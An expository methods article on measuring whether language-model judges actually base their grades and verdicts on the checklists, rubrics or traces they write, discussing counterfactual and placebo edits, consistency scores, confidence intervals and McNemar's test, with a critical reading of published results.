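p(y | do(x)) = Σₘ p(m | x) · Σₓ′ p(y | x′, m) · p(x′)

The factor p(m | x) is how often input x leads to mediator m. The inner sum is the effect of m on the outcome, averaged over all inputs x′ and weighted by how common each one is. Every term on the right-hand side comes from observational data.

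In the checklist experiment, the experimenter chooses the input, so no hidden confounder affects both the input and the grade. To find the total effect of a different answer on the grade, the experimenter can submit that answer and read the grade. The experimenter also sets the checklist, M, directly and doesn't need to infer its effect from observational data. At temperature 0, the front-door formula couldn't be computed in most cases, because the model produces only one checklist for each input, which leaves no data for estimating p(y | x′, m) with any other checklist.

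More seriously, the condition that M lies on every path from X to Y rules out a direct path, which is what the protocol is meant to test for. Suppose the model grades from the student's answer alone and ignores the checklist, and random sampling gives every answer a variety of checklists. Then p(y | x′, m) = p(y | x′), so the inner sum is the overall distribution of grades for every m. The formula therefore gives the same distribution for every x, which wrongly implies that the student's answer has no effect on the grade.

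The diagram X → M → Y can still serve as a hypothesis that the checklist M carries the whole effect of the student's answer X on the decision Y. If it does, Y(x, m) = Y(x′, m) for every pair of answers and every checklist. The direct swap tests this prediction by changing the answer while holding the checklist fixed. Editing the checklist while holding the answer fixed tests only whether M affects Y, and X could also affect Y directly.

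Even as a hypothesis, the diagram fits only some of the tasks. In TabFact and CRUXEval, the decision rule C(M, X) takes the input X as well as M, so a model that does these tasks correctly must have a direct path from X to Y. If the experimenter keeps the query and changes the table, the verdict should become C(m, x′), the result of running that query on the new table. The direct path is a fault only when it leads to a different verdict.

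### What the decision rule adds

Without rule C, the experimenter could tell only whether the grade changed. The rule predicts a grade of 6 after Example A's edit, so a model that gave an 8 or a 3 would fail the test, even though the change would show that the checklist affected the grade.

The prediction is strongest when many decisions are possible. RiceChem's silicon question allows several grades, so a model is unlikely to reach the right grade by chance. AVeriTeC and TabFact allow only two decisions in this test, so if the first verdict was Supported and the edited checklist implies Refuted, any change of verdict is correct. A model that switched its verdict whenever the checklist looked odd would therefore pass every counterfactual edit.

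Edits that leave the decision implied by the rule unchanged don't help with the main comparison, but they are a good control for this. For example, moving the silicon student's credit from item 7 to item 8 is a *placebo*, an intervention that should have no effect. The grade should stay at 7, and if it changes, the model is reacting to something other than the count.

The counting rule in RiceChem also implies that a True mark is worth one point for every student, which the protocol doesn't check. If removing the same mark leaves a strong student's score unchanged but lowers a weak student's by two points, the effect of the checklist depends on the answer, which Imai and colleagues call a causal interaction. They caution that an interaction isn't evidence that the effect of X passes through M, but here it would be evidence against the counting rule.

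### Testing a holistic grade

Many rubrics have no fixed rule for combining ratings into an overall mark. A judge model may rate an essay's argument, evidence and style, then give a mark out of ten that is meant to reflect all three. An experimenter can still edit the ratings, but can only make weaker predictions about the mark, because the ratings don't imply an exact one.

The simplest prediction is the direction in which the overall mark will change. Lowering an essay's rating for evidence shouldn't raise the mark, and over many essays it should usually lower the mark. This prediction works only for criteria where everyone agrees whether a higher rating is better. A lower rating for "uses humour" might count for or against a scientific essay.

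The experimenter can also vary the dose by lowering one rating, then two, then four, and checking whether the final mark keeps falling. Dose matters even when a rule exists. For example, the imaginary model described earlier gives the student's answer twice the weight of the checklist. With the strong answer and six items marked True, its result is about 6.7, which rounds to 7, so a single flip appears to have no effect. With only three items marked True, its result is about 5.7, which rounds to 6, while the counting model would give a 3. An experimenter who flipped only one item would conclude that the weighted model ignores its checklist, but the larger dose shows that it relies on the checklist a little.

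Placebo edits are harder to choose without a rule, because the experimenter has to judge what is irrelevant. Reasonable choices include reordering the criteria or rewording a comment without changing its meaning. If such edits change the overall mark as often as edits to the ratings do, the model is responding to any change in the text rather than to the ratings.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that helps to separate these possibilities. It studies multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. Its benchmark, CADET, breaks 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones, some of which are prerequisites for others. For example, a model might need to work out where the camera stood before it can put a set of pictures in order. For each prerequisite, the experimenters give the model a correct answer in the prompt, an incorrect answer, or no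 answer.

Across 12 models, average accuracy on cognitive tasks was 0.41 unaided and 0.72 with correct prerequisites. Incorrect prerequisites also improved accuracy on these tasks slightly in 10 of the 12 models, but they lowered accuracy on perception and spatial tasks in every model. Some of the benefit on cognitive tasks may therefore come from having the intermediate step laid out, whatever answer it contains. Finding this required all three conditions, because comparing only the unaided and correct ones would have suggested that the models used the content of the answers they received.

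The correct and incorrect answers differed in format as well as correctness, which complicates the comparison between them. When a correct answer concerned a location in the picture, Hu and colleagues also drew it on the image, but they always gave incorrect answers as text alone. They also scored accuracy, so a model that followed a false premise to its logical conclusion counted as wrong, just like a model that was merely confused. The checklist test scores following the false premise as a success.

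For an essay judge, the three states could be accurate ratings, inaccurate ratings and the judge's own ratings. A fourth run with no ratings would be useful because it shows what mark the judge gives from the essay alone. A judge that bypasses its ratings should keep giving that mark after every edit.

### When the answer and the checklist agree

In most ordinary runs, a strong answer comes with a strong checklist, and either might be enough to produce a high grade, which makes them *redundant causes*. Imai and colleagues mention a tradition that defines a causal mechanism as a set of components that always produce the outcome when all are present. Under that definition, one grade can have several sufficient sets at once.

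An edit can fail to reveal a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same grade. The model that takes the higher of its two grades still gives the strong student a 7 after the experimenter removes True marks, because the answer alone supports that grade. This makes the checklist seem to have no effect. But if the experimenter attaches the original checklist to the weak answer, the grade rises from 4 to 7, so the checklist is sufficient to give the weak student a 7 even though it wasn't necessary for the strong student's.

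Hu and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency separately. Their N-Score starts with every prerequisite supplied correctly and gives the share of successes lost when one of them is degraded. Their S-Score starts from the poorer condition and gives the share of failures recovered when one prerequisite improves. In one of their examples, supplying a single prerequisite raised accuracy on the final task from 0.27 to 0.65. The S-Score is the gain divided by the original failure rate:

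S = (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52

Several prerequisites had a low N-Score and a high S-Score. Leaving one of these out did little harm when the others were present, but supplying it alone rescued many failures. This pattern was common in the four strongest models, for which more than one prerequisite could often rescue the task on its own. An experimenter who only removed prerequisites would have judged these prerequisites unimportant.

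For a checklist, the necessity test pairs a strong answer with a degraded checklist, and the sufficiency test pairs a weak answer with an improved checklist. Running both shows much more about how Y depends on x and m than running only one, but it can't establish which cause operated in an ordinary run.

Suppose a model first grades the student's answer, then compares that grade with the count of True marks. It writes its own grade if the two agree and the count if they don't. This model gives C(m) for every combination of answer and checklist, so it passes every edit and every swap, and its row in the table would be 7, 4, 7, 4, the same as the row for the model that only counts. But in an ordinary run where the grade and the count agree, its 7 comes from the student's answer. An experiment that only changes the text and reads the grade therefore can't distinguish the two models.

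## How are the results scored, and what can the scores hide?

Somov and colleagues turn the test's two comparisons, one before the edit and one after it, into scores by counting matches over the N cases of a dataset:

- *Self-consistency*: F_ID = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷ = C(m̂)]. This is the share of cases in which the unedited decision matches the model's own mediator.
- *Post-edit consistency*: F_OOD = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷ* = C(m*)]. This is the share in which the decision after the edit matches the edited mediator.
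- *Strong faithfulness*: F_Strong = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷ = C(m̂) and ŷ* = C(m*)]. This is the share in which both match.
- *Gap*: Δ = F_ID − F_Strong. This is the share that match before the edit but not after it.

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first mediator counts as in-distribution (ID) because the model wrote it, and the second as out-of-distribution (OOD) because the model might never have written it.

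Of the two chemistry cases, Example A counts towards all three shares and Example B only towards F_OOD.

The scores fix the size of all four possible groups of cases. In the later version of *Breaking the Chain*, which is the source of all the real scores below, Qwen-3 32B has an F_ID of 0.85, an F_OOD of 0.86 and an F_Strong of 0.75 on RiceChem. Its cases divide as follows:

| | Consistent after the edit | Inconsistent after the edit |
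|---|---|---|
| **Consistent before** | 75% | 10% |
| **Inconsistent before** | 11% | 4% |

Δ, the 10% in the top right, counts only the cases where this model lost consistency. The model gained consistency in another 11%, so its overall consistency rose by one percentage point. Readers can easily mistake Δ for the overall fall in consistency.

### Three imaginary models

Suppose the decision is a two-way verdict, such as Supported or Refuted, and every edit reverses the verdict that the mediator implies. A *follower* always gives the implied verdict. A *bypasser* ignores the mediator, but its verdict agrees with its own mediator 90% of the time. A *guesser* picks a verdict at random.

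| Model | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypasser | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Guesser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bypasser repeats its first verdict after every edit, so its verdict on an edited case is correct only in the 10% of cases where it originally disagreed with the mediator. These accidental matches account for its entire F_OOD of 0.1.

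A gap of 0.25 doesn't by itself show bypass, because the guesser produces one without a stored verdict. It has a half chance of matching each time, so it matches both before and after the edit in a quarter of cases and only before the edit in another quarter. The resulting gap is larger than 18 of the 24 that Somov and colleagues report for AVeriTeC and TabFact, the two datasets with a two-way verdict.

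Random counting errors can produce a similar gap. Suppose a model always bases its decision on the checklist but miscounts at random in 30% of its replies. It would score 0.7 before the edit, 0.7 after it and 0.49 on both, so Δ would be 0.21. Somov and colleagues report average gaps of about 0.18 to 0.23 for RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval.

The scores can also understate bypass. If a fifth of the edits left the implied verdict unchanged, the bypasser's decision would usually still match that verdict in those cases. Its F_Strong would rise from 0 to 0.18 and its gap would shrink to 0.72, even though it never used the mediator.

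### Small gaps and the retention rate

A model can lose only the consistency it started with, so the gap Δ can't exceed F_ID. Gemma-2 2B has an F_ID of 0.04 on TabFact, which limits its gap to 0.04. Llama-3.2 3B scores 0.00 on every TabFact measure, so its gap is zero, the same as the follower's.

The *retention rate* corrects for this by dividing F_Strong by F_ID. It is the share of initially consistent cases that stay consistent after the edit. The follower retains 100%, the guesser 50% and the bypasser none. The published scores give these rates for four real models:

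| Model and dataset | F_ID | F_Strong | Δ | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, RiceChem | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 77% |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 22% |

Of the two RiceChem models, Llama-3.1 8B has the smaller gap, but it was consistent in only about a third of cases before any edit, and it became inconsistent in a larger proportion of those cases.

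Retention rates are hard to compare across datasets because guessing retains a different share of cases in each. It retains half the cases when there are two verdicts, about a ninth when there are nine equally likely grades, and almost none when the answer can be any output of a Python function. The 43% retention rate on AVeriTeC may therefore be less impressive than the 22% on CRUXEval.

The rate is also unstable when F_ID is small. For Gemma-2 2B on TabFact, it is 0.02/0.04, or 50%, but because both scores are rounded to two decimals, the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 71%. The cases behind the rate also differ from model to model. A model that is consistent only on short checklists might retain most of them because short checklists are easy to count.

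For these reasons, the retention rate should appear beside F_ID, not replace it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with agents that carry out long security tasks. To test whether an agent can reuse a piece of information, the paper reports the success rate for all runs, the number of runs that found the information, and how many of those runs succeeded.

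### Sorting the failures

All four scores treat every mismatch alike. Suppose an edit lowers the count on a RiceChem checklist from 7 to 4, and the model's new grade isn't 4. The failure could take several forms:

- The model kept the old decision and wrote 7 again.
- The model gave some third answer, such as 5.
- The program could not parse the reply, perhaps because the model started a new checklist instead of writing a number.

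Only a repeated 7 suggests bypass, because the model would give that grade if the edit had no effect. A 5 shows that the grade changed, though the model may have miscounted or given the checklist partial weight. An unreadable reply doesn't show what the grade depends on. Two models that each failed 200 of 1,000 cases would have the same gap, even if one failed only by repeating its old grade and the other only by breaking the output format.

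If only two verdicts are possible and a model was consistent before an edit that reverses the implied verdict, any readable failure after the edit must repeat the old verdict. This is true even of a model that is guessing, so sorting failures by type is more informative on RiceChem and CRUXEval, which allow more than two answers.

Some published scores look like the result of parsing problems. Llama-3.2 3B has an F_OOD of 0.00 on TabFact, over 1,252 cases. Random guessing would have matched about half the edited queries, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse the model's verdicts. Parsing problems also seem likely for Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose accuracy on AVeriTeC is 0.40 under the standard prompt and 0.04 under a prompt that warns of possible edits. Confusion between two options shouldn't make a model wrong 96% of the time, so unreadable replies may account for part of its AVeriTeC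 gap of 0.35. Somov and colleagues do mention parsing failures in models they had trained further. They inspected the output by hand and traced unstable scores for Llama-3.1 8B mainly to trouble with the required format.

How often output is unreadable depends on the format. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) classified 1,495 faulty model-written specifications in formal languages. Of the 220 faulty constraint problems, 134 would not run, while all 187 faulty planning problems ran but had the wrong meaning. A TabFact query must also run before it can imply a verdict, so a low F_ID on TabFact may partly reflect broken queries.

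A mismatch can also be the experimenter's fault. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) flagged document-editing tasks on which every tested model scored below 80%, then used a language model to classify the cause of each failure. The possible causes were an evaluator that failed to recognize a correct output, a prompt that made the task impossible even for a perfect model, or a real failure by the models. The researchers fixed the evaluator, rewrote or deleted the faulty tasks, and reran the tests. In the checklist test, AVeriTeC would be the first candidate for this check, because its instructions never state how the answers determine the verdict.

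### Sampling error

Even a perfectly repeatable model has uncertain scores, because another set of students or claims would have given somewhat different ones. For a proportion p measured on N independent cases, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. With AVeriTeC's 178 cases and a proportion near 0.5, that is about ±7 points. It is about ±3 points on RiceChem and TabFact and between 3 and 4 on CRUXEval. Somov and colleagues print their main scores without intervals.

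The retention rate is even less certain because it uses only part of the dataset. Qwen-3 8B was consistent on about 128 AVeriTeC claims before the edit and stayed consistent on about 55 of them, or 43%. The interval around that rate runs from roughly 35% to 52%, so the model's rate may be no different from the guesser's 50%.

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when the score is exactly 0 or 1, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which avoids both problems, or a simple Bayesian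 interval.

Uncertainty from small samples matters most when researchers split the results by type of edit. Somov and colleagues compare corrections with counterfactual edits and leave out models with fewer than 10 cases of either type. If a model is consistent on 5 of 10 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but RiceChem's 1,233 answers come from only four exam questions. Answers to the same question share a checklist, so if a model misapplies one checklist, it may misgrade hundreds of students. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions when it estimates uncertainty, which keeps related cases together. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. But four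 questions are very few to resample, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clusters also gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. Reporting results for each of the four questions would be more useful. The ±3 points describe what might happen with other students answering these same questions, not with a new exam.

### Comparing decisions before and after

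F_ID and F_OOD come from the same cases, so their errors are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences question by question when comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model before and after an edit.

*McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947, does this for yes-or-no outcomes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to check whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged its accuracy. The test sets aside every case with the same result both times. If L is the number of cases that lost consistency and G the number that gained it, the statistic is

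(L − G)² / (L + G)

If there were no real difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With few cases, the experimenter can calculate the probability exactly, as for a series of coin tosses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method solves 8 that previously failed and fails 1 that was previously solved. Only those 9 problems enter the calculation, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

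On AVeriTeC, the rounded scores for Qwen-3 8B imply about 73 losses and 18 gains. The statistic is about 33, far too large to be due to chance. On RiceChem, Qwen-3 32B has about 123 losses and 136 gains, and the statistic is 0.65, which chance could easily produce.

Treating the two scores as independent would make the standard error too large for some models and too small for others. Kübler and colleagues consider a model with about 50% accuracy whose score changes on about 10% of questions. Assuming independence makes that model's standard error more than twice as large as it should be. For the bypasser, a match before the edit guarantees a mismatch after it, so assuming independence makes the standard error about 30% too small.

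McNemar's test examines the net fall, F_ID − F_OOD, rather than Δ. The net fall is useful to report alongside the gap because it is 0.8 for the bypasser and zero for the guesser. But if a bypasser's decisions matched its own mediator only half the time, editing the mediator would remove the match in those cases and create one in the rest. Its net fall would then be zero, even though it never changes its decision to match an edit.

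### The placebo edit

A decision can change for reasons other than the edited item, such as the prefix and its slightly different grade label. Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different replies. Kübler and colleagues explain that computers round numbers at every step, so the order of the calculations affects the result, and a model's replies can vary with the hardware or with the other requests it processes at the same time.

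A placebo edit, such as moving the silicon student's credit from item 7 to item 8, measures these effects together. It also distinguishes the guesser, which changes its verdict half the time after either a real edit or a placebo, from the bypasser, which never changes it. The follower changes its verdict after every real edit and never after a placebo.

Shao and colleagues use the same kind of control. When they suspected that agents were failing because they lacked one piece of information, they gave some runs that information and others an irrelevant message with the same number of bytes and lines. Their main comparison is between these two groups on matched tasks, using an exact McNemar test. Comparing against runs that received no message would mix the effect of the information with the effect of being interrupted. The equivalent for a checklist is to compare consistency after the real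 edit and after the placebo on the same cases.

Asking a question again can have a large effect on accuracy. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) studies systems in which a model takes a second pass at a question, and splits the change in accuracy into the effects of solving the question again, the scaffold around the earlier draft, and the draft's content. For one pair of models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, solving again raised accuracy from 33.3% to 89.9%. The draft's content lowered it by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Someone who compared only the accuracy before and after the second pass would have attributed the improvement to the draft.

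The placebo should also be as unfamiliar to the model as the real edit. In free-form reasoning, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that inserting sentences the model hadn't written had little effect on its decisions, and that the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. If the placebo were the model's own unedited checklist and the real edit were a checklist it would never write, that unfamiliarity could explain the difference in results.

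A model that bypasses its mediator still passes the placebo whenever its original verdict agreed with the mediator, so passing is not evidence that a model uses its mediator. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern from editing single premises in a reasoning task about paths through a graph. By the last stage of training, the model was right on 96.8% of examples when the edit preserved the answer and on 20.9% of the same examples when the edit changed it. The model may have ignored the edits, but the paper notes that the gap could also arise if edits that change the answer are harder to generalize to.

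## What have the experiments found?

The models that Somov and colleagues tested often follow an edited mediator, but few do so reliably, and the results differ widely between tasks. The table gives averages over all twelve models in the later version of their paper. Scores below come from that version unless attributed to the first.

| Dataset | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
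| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points for every dataset except TabFact. That range matches their own results only without Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model. With it, the average gap is 24 points on both AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. The AVeriTeC means they quote, 0.72 for F_ID and 0.49 for F_Strong, also fit the other eleven models, while their TabFact means include the largest model. They don't mention excluding the largest model from any average, and the differences are too small to affect their argument.

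### Results by dataset

On RiceChem, models gave the grade implied by the edited checklist 58% of the time on average. The exam questions have six to eight items, so random guessing would match that grade about one time in eight. When the edit corrected the checklist, a model could also reach the implied grade from the student's answer alone, but average accuracy on this dataset is only 28%. The edited checklist must therefore influence many of the grades.

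The CRUXEval average is harder to interpret because a model that computes the output directly from the code can pass a correction without using the trace. The corrected trace and the code imply the same output. Average accuracy on CRUXEval is 40%, higher than the 30% post-edit consistency. Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, which is better evidence that traces matter, because a model that ignored the trace would fail nearly all counterfactual edits.

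AVeriTeC and TabFact allow only two verdicts, so averages of 55% and 48% after the edit are close to chance. Somov and colleagues call the TabFact figure relatively high and take it as a sign that models react to edited queries. The average alone doesn't support that, although the two largest Qwen models, at 71% and 77%, do clearly better than chance.

TabFact is also the only dataset on which average consistency rises after the edit. Eleven of the twelve models match the edited query more often than they matched their own, and the twelfth scores zero both times. Consistency probably rises because the models' own queries often fail to run or don't express what the model meant, while the edited ones start from a correct query. The gap on TabFact is small mostly because consistency was low before the edit. The averages imply a retention rate of about 75%, close to the 72% on RiceChem.

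Individual models vary much more than the averages suggest. Each cell below gives F_ID followed by F_Strong.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 → 0.17 | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.11 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.13 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.65 | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.16 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.31 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.24 |
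| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.16 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 → 0.55 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.22 → 0.15 | 0.46 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.43 |

### Do larger models rely on the mediator more?

On RiceChem, larger models have higher retention rates. The rate is 39% for Qwen-3 1.7B and 88% for Qwen-3 32B. In the Llama family, it rises from 18% for the 3B model to 91% for the 70B model. Somov and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at turning a checklist into a grade.

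The gaps that remain in the largest models may just be due to counting errors. Qwen-3 32B has an F_ID of 0.85 and an F_OOD of 0.86, so independent mistakes in the two replies would produce a gap of 0.85 × (1 − 0.86), or about 12 points. The observed gap is 10. The same calculation gives 14 points for Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose observed gap is 13, and 16 points for Llama-3.1 70B, whose observed gap is 6. These gaps are therefore not evidence that the three models rely less on an edited checklist than on their own.

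On CRUXEval, by contrast, the gap mostly grows with model size in the Qwen family. From the smallest model to the largest, the gaps are 0.13, 0.32, 0.25, 0.32, 0.42 and 0.58. Part of this increase is built into the score, because the gap cannot exceed F_ID, which rises from 0.26 to 0.74. But post-edit consistency, which is how often a model matches the edited trace, also falls, from 0.35 for the 8B model to 0.27 for the 14B and 32B models and 0.17 for the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The 1.7B model has a higher rate than the largest, at 0.26.

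Somov and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger coding ability can compute the output from the function and its arguments, so it needs the trace less. That is plausible for Qwen, but the Llama results don't fit the pattern. Llama-3.1 70B matches 47% of edited traces, compared with 29% for the 8B model, and both retain about 70% of their initial consistency. Greater size or coding ability alone can't explain why the trace loses influence in Qwen but not in Llama. The families also differ in their training data and in how they handle a reply that someone else has begun, and the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

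The gap also differs by model family on AVeriTeC. The two Falcon models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, have gaps of 0.10 and 0.11, smaller than those of any Qwen model. Among the Qwen models, the gap is below 0.20 for the two smallest and between 0.35 and 0.41 for the other four. The result for the largest Qwen model is weak evidence because, as noted earlier, the program seems to have been unable to read many of its verdicts.

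On TabFact, increasing model size mainly improves self-consistency, meaning that the model's queries match its verdicts more often. Qwen's self-consistency score (F_ID) rises from 0.11 to 0.66 with size, while its retention rate, the share of that consistency it keeps, rises only from about 73% to 85%.

### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Somov and colleagues plotted each model's success with corrections and with counterfactual edits. Most models did better with counterfactual edits, although corrections ought to be easier to follow because only they agree with the student's answer. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact, also present on CRUXEval, and smallest on AVeriTeC. The researchers conclude that models are easier to disrupt than to correct.

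If true, this would be a problem for a teacher who wants to fix a faulty rubric, since fixing mistakes is the practical reason for making rubrics editable. But the experiment corrected only the mediators that the model had filled in wrongly, and those cases are probably harder on average.

Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and a model follows any edit on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. It writes a correct mediator, such as a rubric or checklist, for 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. Counterfactual edits change correct mediators, so most would be made on easy cases, and the model would follow 82% of them. Corrections fix incorrect mediators, so most would be made on hard cases, and the model would follow 58%. The 24-point gap would come from the difficulty of the cases, not the kind of edit.

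Length may explain some of the difficulty. TabFact queries contain 1 to 14 attributes and CRUXEval traces 3 to 15 steps, and longer ones are harder to write correctly and harder to execute once corrected. AVeriTeC's checklists have at most seven questions and usually far fewer, which would fit its smaller asymmetry. But RiceChem's checklists differ in length by only two items, so length can't easily account for a strong asymmetry there. The size of the edit may also matter, because a counterfactual edit to a RiceChem checklist flips one item, while a correction may change several and move the grade further from the model's first one.

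The scoring could also contribute. The figure's caption labels both axes "faithfulness" but doesn't specify whether they show F_OOD or F_Strong. A model that makes mistakes in its checklist may also be more likely to misapply the counting rule, as Qwen-3 8B apparently did in Example B. Under F_Strong, such a case would count as a failed correction even though the new grade matched the corrected checklist.

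The result for Qwen3-235B-A22B on CRUXEval casts doubt on the claim that every model follows counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The model's F_OOD of 0.17 is a weighted average of its success rates on the two kinds of edit, so if the claim held, it would pass fewer than 17% of corrections. That is hard to accept, because in a correction the correct trace and the code agree, and the model predicts the output correctly 71% of the time under the ordinary prompt. Either this model is an exception to the asymmetry, its corrected cases are extremely hard, or something went wrong with the format of its replies.

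An experimenter could settle the matter by supplying both the reference mediator and an altered version of it for each student, whatever the model wrote in its first reply, and comparing the two results within each case. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) uses a similar design to study how models read sets of pictures. It keeps the context and question fixed and repairs two intermediate representations independently, which allows it to compare each combination of repairs on matched items. It tests only repairs, but an experimenter could add a harmful edit as another condition.

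The existing runs may allow a partial check. Twelve models answered the same questions and made different mistakes, so one student's answer will often have received a correction with one model and a counterfactual edit with another. Comparing the two kinds of edit within each student's answer, and adjusting for each model's overall performance, would remove much of the effect of difficulty. That effect may not be the same everywhere. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into free-form reasoning and observes what the model writes next, argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters.

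### The two versions disagree about AVeriTeC

The first version reported failures in up to 60% of cases and an average AVeriTeC gap of 0.48 across eight models. The later version's scores give an average gap of 0.20 for the same models. The later version has one gap of nearly 60 points, for Qwen3-235B-A22B on CRUXEval, but the first version included neither that model nor that dataset.

The averages below cover the eight models that appear in both versions. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions under the standard prompt, before any edit.

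| Score | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, F_Strong | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| AVeriTeC, F_Strong | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TabFact, F_Strong | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RiceChem, accuracy | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| AVeriTeC, accuracy | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| TabFact, accuracy | 0.64 | 0.39 |

On RiceChem, no model's F_Strong changed by more than 0.01. On AVeriTeC, it rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for Falcon-3 3B and from 0.21 to 0.60 for Qwen-3 1.7B. These increases are too large to come from sampling error, which is about seven points, and repeated runs at temperature 0 should give nearly the same replies.

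Qwen-3 8B changed differently. Its gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.41, mainly because its baseline consistency (F_ID) fell from 0.93 to 0.72. Its F_Strong barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.31. In the first version, its gap was almost equal to that of Qwen-3 1.7B. In the later version, the 1.7B model's gap is only 0.17, so even the ranking of the models on this dataset depends on the version.

Accuracy fell sharply on AVeriTeC and TabFact. Since accuracy is measured without an edit, at least part of the change must come from the first query or from how the program scored it. Possible causes are the prompt, its worked examples, the choice of cases and the program that reads the replies. Results on AVeriTeC would be especially sensitive to the examples, because they are the model's only guide to that dataset's verdict rule.

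The TabFact results suggest more directly that the later program couldn't parse Llama-3.2 3B's verdicts. In the first version, the model had an accuracy of 0.57 and an F_Strong of 0.23, the highest of the eight models. Both scores are 0.00 in the later version, while no other model's F_Strong on TabFact changed by more than 0.03.

Neither version explains the different numbers, and the revision seems incomplete. The text of an appendix in the later version gives Falcon-3 7B an F_Strong of 0.46 on AVeriTeC under the standard prompt, but the table beside it gives 0.76. Where the later version discusses the external tool, it still cites AVeriTeC gaps of up to 0.63, although the largest in its main results is 0.41.

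The RiceChem results deserve more confidence because they held up after the revision. The AVeriTeC gap depends on the prompt and scoring program as well as the model, so neither version gives a stable figure for how far language models bypass checklists in fact-checking. Both versions find that consistency falls after the edit, which is a safer conclusion than the size of the gap. Publishing the raw replies and the share that the program couldn't parse would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

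### How far the results extend

The twelve open-weight models come from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, and none is a leading commercial model from 2026. The Qwen models ran without their reasoning mode, and Somov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Only RiceChem, which has four exam questions, uses a grading rubric as the mediator. The paper therefore provides little direct evidence about essay rubrics or about judges that reason at length before giving a mark.

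There seems to be no independent replication on the same datasets. The closest outside experiment is *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), which gave two small Qwen 3 models lists of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", with made-up words as names. To answer a question, the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write each intermediate result as a numbered step.

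The researchers kept only the runs with a correct answer in the correct format, which left 224 of 250 for the 4B model and 120 of 250 for the 1.7B model. They replaced the result of one step with a different name, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The facts included where the new name led, so each edit implied a particular final answer. The 4B model gave that answer in 88.2% of cases and the 1.7B model in 67.6%.

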